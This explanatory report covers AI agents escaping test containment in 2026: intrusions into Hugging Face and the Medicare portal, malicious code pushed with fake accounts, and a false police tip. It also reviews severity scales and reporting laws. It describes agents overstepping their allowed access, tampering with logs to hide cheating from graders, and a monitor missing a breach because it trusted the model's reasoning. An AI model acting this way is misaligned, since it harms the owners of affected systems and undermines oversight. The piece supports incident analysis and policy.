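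The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions during the tests. AISI found no real-world harm but considered this "a serious incident".

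Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal did not begin with a hacking exercise at all. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

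| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw |

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

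Albanese still called the breach "unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been affected.

The delay was itself a hazard, because for 84 days Services Australia did not know about a flaw that a human attacker could also have found. OpenAI had the incident on record for at least 29 days before it sent the email. A company that judges severity only by what its agent did will overlook the risk of someone else exploiting the flaw, and so may see little reason to hurry.

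### How serious were the incidents?

The worst cases in this table are inferences about what could have followed, not findings by the companies.

| Incident | Realised harm | Plausible worst case | Judgement by the developer or tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Theft of credentials, code and private data | Malicious code reaches developers who use the platform | OpenAI: an "outlier scenario", but also a "critical shift" in security |
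| Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents | Theft of credentials and data, deletion of records | A hospital loses access to patients' records | Anthropic in July: closer to an operational failure; in September: "serious" |
| UK test | None found | Many people install the software with the malicious code in it | AISI: "a serious incident" |
| Medicare portal | Access to non-public files | Exposure of patients' records | OpenAI: no evidence of access to patient or personal data |
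| Philadelphia tip | One false entry in the tip records | Detectives pursue an innocent person | Anthropic: "minimal" impact |

The argument for a low rating is that the damage was small and the agents were only trying to finish their tasks. Anthropic emphasises that its models never pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents, however, did work together, and some tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders, although the logs stayed intact.

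A narrow goal makes some outcomes less likely. An agent trying to get a test answer has no reason to cause as much damage as possible, and it may stop once it has the answer. The goal also suggests a remedy, which is to remove impossible tasks. But a narrow goal does not make the damage less severe for the victim. If an agent deletes a hospital's medication records while looking for a password, the patients are in the same danger as if it had been trying to harm them.

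The argument for a high rating is that many of these events were near misses, whose outcome depended on whose systems the agents happened to reach. Mythos 5 did not choose the 15 systems that ran its package. If an intrusion into one in every hundred systems could endanger lives, the chance of reaching at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 percent. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented to show how a harmless result can be partly luck. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of its name, and a power company could have had the same name.

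Reaching such a system would not be enough to kill anyone. In a power grid, an agent would also have to get from the office network to the control equipment, change something important and get past any separate safety devices. An analyst should estimate the chance of each step instead of assuming a blackout. There is already some evidence that an agent could take at least one of these steps, because Opus 4.7 deleted live records.

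The best solution is to give each incident two ratings, one for the harm that happened and one for the harm that could plausibly have followed. With a single rating, people have to either exaggerate the damage or ignore the risk of something worse. The Philadelphia tip would rate low for actual harm and perhaps moderate for potential harm. The Hugging Face breach would rate at least moderate for actual harm, since the intrusion and theft were real, and high for potential harm.

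Outside investigators can help with the second rating, which depends on information that only the companies have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI announced that the two would publish an independent report. Anthropic also agreed to a METR investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

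Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, before METR's investigation began. The incident was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had missed in its July search. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, given what the company missed in July.

### Pauses, blocked connections and a delayed release

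Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the first day of its search. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Cybersecurity tests had resumed by the end of August with a new live monitor. If an agent tries to escape, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

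The company also requires outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed and that each task has a solution. They must also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

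In October, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. The Philadelphia tip shows that the August measures were too narrow, because they concentrated on cybersecurity tests and this model was only browsing. It does not show that those measures failed, since the model sent the tip in July.

OpenAI shut down the tests involved in the Hugging Face breach and removed the agents' access to the internal service. It now requires risky code to run in stronger isolation, with two separate layers of network controls. It also delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices.

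The change most relevant to 27 June is that OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. In June, an evaluation continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. The new rule should prevent a repeat of the June decision to continue, if the monitor rates the alert as severe.

AISI has also improved its isolation and monitoring. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The severity of these incidents is a separate question from whether existing laws required the companies to report them.

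### Do the new controls work?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own tests on past incidents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public products reduced agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviours seen in its incidents.

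These results are encouraging, but developers already knew what those attacks looked like. Anthropic's test of a different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, is more informative. Anthropic found that this monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had reasoned that the systems were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The same false assumption removed the model's reason to hold back and kept the monitor from flagging what it did. The water plant operator who relied on the AI's own dashboard had a similar problem. A monitor that looks at network traffic would be more independent, because it could detect a connection to a real company regardless of what the model wrote about it.

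Newer models also behave better in simulations. In a copy of the test that led to the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent. Even the lower rate is far too high for the models to be relied on. At that rate, the chance of at least one severely harmful action in ten runs with the same faulty setup would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent.

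The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but mentioned being tested more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. If awareness explains much of it, the models could behave worse on a real task.

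Both companies say the safeguards in their public products would have blocked or flagged most of the dangerous actions. This matters for ordinary users, but some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything, but the Medicare agent, which was another company's, had only a research task.

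Even rare failures add up over many runs. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, so a million similar runs would produce about 43 harmful ones. Developers therefore need to isolate agents as well as rely on the model's good behaviour. They also need to monitor the agents because isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

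Developers could test the monitoring by planting escape attempts in their own evaluations and counting how many it catches. If it catches all of 300 varied attempts, developers can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about one in a hundred attempts of those kinds. An agent might still find a kind of escape that nobody had planted, so developers should disconnect the internet in any test that can run without it.

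## Severity scales and legal thresholds for reporting AI incidents

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI decided for itself how serious the event was, when to report it and which inbox to send the report to. Severity scales and reporting laws could leave companies with fewer of these decisions. But most such scales and laws are based on harm that has already happened, so they work poorly for incidents in which an agent breaks out of a test but does little damage.

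### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on media reports. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of the 13 kinds come from a framework by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which is damage to people's ability to tell what is true.

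The table shows the levels for two kinds of harm. It paraphrases the closely related definitions that MIT FutureTech gave experts for a survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Level | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, but nobody dies | Exposure of up to 1,000 people's identifiable data |
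| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | Exposure of up to 1 million people's identifiable data |
| 4. Severe | From about 100 to 1 million deaths | Exposure of over 1 million people's data, or the collapse of privacy across a society |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's survival | A state that watches everyone, or the end of privacy worldwide |

On this scale, the Cruise crash caused only "minor" physical harm, because the woman survived. The bands are very wide, as in many risk matrices, and level 4 covers both a hundred deaths and several hundred thousand. Levels are not comparable between columns. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the rating tool, does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

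The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, break down an earlier version from 10 June 2026, which had 1,498:

| Type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 |
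| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 |

Reported incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in TIME. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 additions to the database between May and July 2026. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

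### How far the ratings can be trusted

The evidence that the model's ratings match expert judgement is limited. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity, corrected for chance, was only 0.31 out of 1. Several language models matched the reviewers' final consensus at least that well.

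This is a low standard, and the comparison favours the models. The reviewers' score measures how well their first attempts matched each other, while the models were compared with a consensus the reviewers reached after discussing their mistakes. The pilot suggests that a good model is about as reliable as a single expert, which is not very reliable. In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that about 20 percent of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two points on the physical harm scale can separate an injury from a hundred deaths, although the errors were more common for harms without numerical levels.

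Models seem better at deciding whether an incident belongs to a topic than at judging its severity. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement about which reports described injuries from automated vehicles. Agreement was 0.69 between a model and people, and 0.56 among the people. Only a few people took part, but the result suggests that the tracker is more useful for finding similar incidents than for comparing their severity.

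Even perfect severity ratings would not show how much harm AI causes. The database depends on voluntary reports, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, so they could not have reported it. *A pragmatic classification framework* adds that incident counts depend on people's willingness to report, how widely they use AI, and how often that use does harm. If use tripled while reports doubled, reported incidents per use would fall by a third.

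The tracker also rates each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up over many events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of Grok, a chatbot whose users created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. They estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3, but that the pattern across millions reaches 4 or 5.

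Some harm does not occur as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method that banks use for fraud: measure the normal level of harm and raise an alarm when harm exceeds that level by more than a set tolerance. A developer might have to report a rise from 0.07 to 0.1 percent, for instance. This method would detect an increase, but a constant high level could come to seem normal.

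### AI Harmonics

A different approach is to rank kinds of harm without deciding how much worse one level is than the next. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, put nine groups of people in order, from those for whom harm is least severe to those for whom it is most severe. Artists are at the bottom and the general public is at the top. For each kind of harm, they count how often it affects each group, draw a curve from the results and use the area under it as the score. This is equivalent to a simple formula:

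score = (average rank − 0.5) / number of ranks

Suppose there are only three groups, and 80 percent of the cases of some harm affect the lowest group and 10 percent affect each of the other two. The average rank is 1.3 and the score is 0.27. If 80 percent affected the highest group instead, the average rank would be 2.7 and the score 0.73.

In a set of 816 expert annotations, political and economic harm scored highest (0.85), and financial and business harm lowest (0.51). The ranking barely changed when Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups of affected people. But when the groups could be in any order, the score for political and economic harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86. The result therefore depends on the judgement that harm to the general public is worse than harm to workers or vulnerable people, which many would dispute.

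The method does not fully avoid the problem of distances either, because averaging ranks treats every step between neighbouring ranks as equal. The same kind of assumption makes FMEA's risk priority numbers unreliable.

Giudici and colleagues applied the score to the MIT ratings. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest (0.36) and environmental harm lowest (0.25), which correspond to average ratings of about 1.7 and 1.0. When they measured how concentrated the ratings were, the order almost reversed, with environmental harm first and malicious content last.

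The reversal makes sense because concentration is highest when every incident gets the same rating, and the tracker rates nearly every incident's environmental harm as "negligible". Giudici and colleagues warn that a high concentration value does not mean greater severity. A regulator who overlooked that warning could prioritise the kind of harm for which the tracker has the least evidence.

### Events in which only the safeguards failed

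The nuclear industry's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, from an anomaly to a major accident such as Chernobyl, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters assess the harm to people and the environment, the loss of control over radiation inside the plant, and the failure of safety layers, and the highest of the three ratings determines the event's level.

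In 1989, a fire at Spain's Vandellòs nuclear plant disabled several safety systems. No radioactive material escaped, but the event is rated level 3 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, the highest level for a failure of safety layers alone. A similar scale for AI could rate an agent's escape by how many safeguards remained between it and serious harm. This would be harder than rating a reactor event, because reactor engineers have a documented list of safety layers and a good idea of the worst possible release. AI developers would first have to document their own layers and estimate what an agent could do if all of them failed.

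Scales that treat near misses differently can disagree completely about the same event. Suppose a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, and a child jumps back just in time. An older scale in the AI Incident Database counts people who were "almost gravely injured or killed", while the MIT levels count only actual injuries:

| Outcome | MIT levels for physical harm | Older database scale |
|---|---|---|
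| The child escapes | 1 of 5 (negligible) | 4 of 5 (severe) |
| The child dies | 3 of 5 (substantial) | 4 of 5 (severe) |

The MIT levels don't show how close the child came to dying, and the older scale gives a narrow escape the same rating as a death. Rating actual and potential harm separately would avoid both problems. Gomez and colleagues did this for a real incident at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. They rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm, if someone had exploited the flaw, at 4 to 5.

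### What the laws require

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems generally must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

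The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets the definition narrowly in some places. Disruption is irreversible if, for example, infrastructure needs rebuilding or essential data is permanently lost. A breach of fundamental rights must be significant and large in scale to count. But the AI system can be an indirect cause, so an incident counts if a system misreads a scan and a doctor harms the patient by relying on the result.

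California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to harm such as death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
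- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count in a test designed to bring out such deception.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The 50-person threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but far above any harm that AI agents are known to have caused in 2026.

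Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both shorten the 15-day period to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California.

California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply, but a wide range of harm falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would not meet either threshold. The EU's wording covers more, but a developer may not be able to tell from its own data whether harm to someone's health was "serious".

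The EU's rules for digital failures in finance are a useful compromise. Their criteria include effects on more than 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and losses above €100,000. A firm can check most of these figures within a day. It must also count related incidents with the same cause together.

### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and stole credentials, code and private data from Hugging Face. The table compares the breach with the main legal conditions for reporting an incident.

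| Law | Condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Death or serious harm to health | No |
| EU | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU | Breach of fundamental rights obligations | Doubtful: the agents took private data, but probably not on a large enough scale |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful: it depends on whether stolen data and repair costs count |
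| California | Death or injury after loss of control | No |
| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No: the damage was far below the threshold |
| California | Deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Some agents tried to tamper with logs to hide cheating from automated graders, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that fooling a grader is different from subverting the company's controls, or that the attempt did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's definition.

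OpenAI nevertheless reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has interpreted serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also think a research exemption may put such tests outside the Act. One of the two models was never meant for release, which may strengthen that argument.

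The AI Office found OpenAI's report insufficient. Fischer and Presta write that it then opened an investigation, but the formal stage had apparently not begun, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. These could clarify whether a break-in during testing is a serious incident. Until then, companies cannot tell whether the law requires them to report one, or which company's example to follow.

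### The American practices of October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent escapes containment. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, summarises two of their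 definitions:

- A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A control near miss did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The Hugging Face breach clearly fits the first definition, and an episode involving an Anthropic model probably does too. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Anthropic's tests led to 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, so a scale based on harm would rate the episode as negligible, even though the model had left its test environment and acted on a real government system.

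Under the practices, developers should also preserve evidence after an incident, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They should keep logs that an agent cannot easily alter, which would help with agents like OpenAI's that try to hide what they did.

These definitions are better suited to AI agents than California's because they are based on loss of control. But the practices are voluntary, and a company still has to judge whether an action was "significant". The definitions also leave out most misuse. An event does not count as a control incident if the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions.

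### Should companies have to report near misses?

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. The main argument for such a duty is that near misses are more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner. If one escape in a hundred led to serious harm, a regulator that collected every escape would have about a hundred times as many cases to study as one that collected only the harmful ones. Hoefer points out that near misses can reveal weaknesses that repeatedly come close to causing failure, while an accident shows what failed once. If OpenAI had shared what it saw on 27 June, when its agents were already moving through its network, other companies could have checked their own tests.

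Developers are often the only ones who can see the danger. A company may know that its model helped someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next, and police investigating an attack may not know that AI was involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that new abilities can appear unexpectedly after a model is in use, so checks before release cannot replace reporting.

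There are also serious objections, the first of which is the number of reports. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 sets off an alert, it would have to send 100 reports a day. Most would be trivial, and officials might miss the important one, just as operators can start ignoring an alarm that is usually false.

The need for secrecy also makes reporting difficult. A useful report explains exactly how an agent escaped containment, so a leaked report could help an attacker exploit the same flaw before anyone fixes it. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the details of their models private.

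Blame may be the hardest problem to solve. Hoefer warns that a candid report could give plaintiffs or prosecutors a record of what a company knew and when. The company's lawyers might then find it safest to write less or look less closely. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file. They also want reporting to cover the businesses that deploy AI, because the developer of a freely downloadable model cannot see what its users' agents do.

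These objections justify limiting the duty to report near misses, but not abandoning it. International health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people die. Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of AI events to be reported in the same way, including the theft of model weights and the developer's loss of control. The list should also include cases where an agent reaches a stranger's computer. Companies could group less serious events by cause and report them every few months to keep the volume manageable.

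International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. A similar rule for AI could keep incident reports confidential if a company files them promptly, and prevent courts from using them against it. The company should still face consequences if other evidence proves that it repeatedly ignored the same warning.

A reporting deadline also helps only if companies look for incidents. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not discover it until late September. California's 15-day reporting period would have started only then, so most of the delay would have been within the rules. Any duty to report near misses should therefore come with a duty to monitor agents and review their logs within a fixed time.
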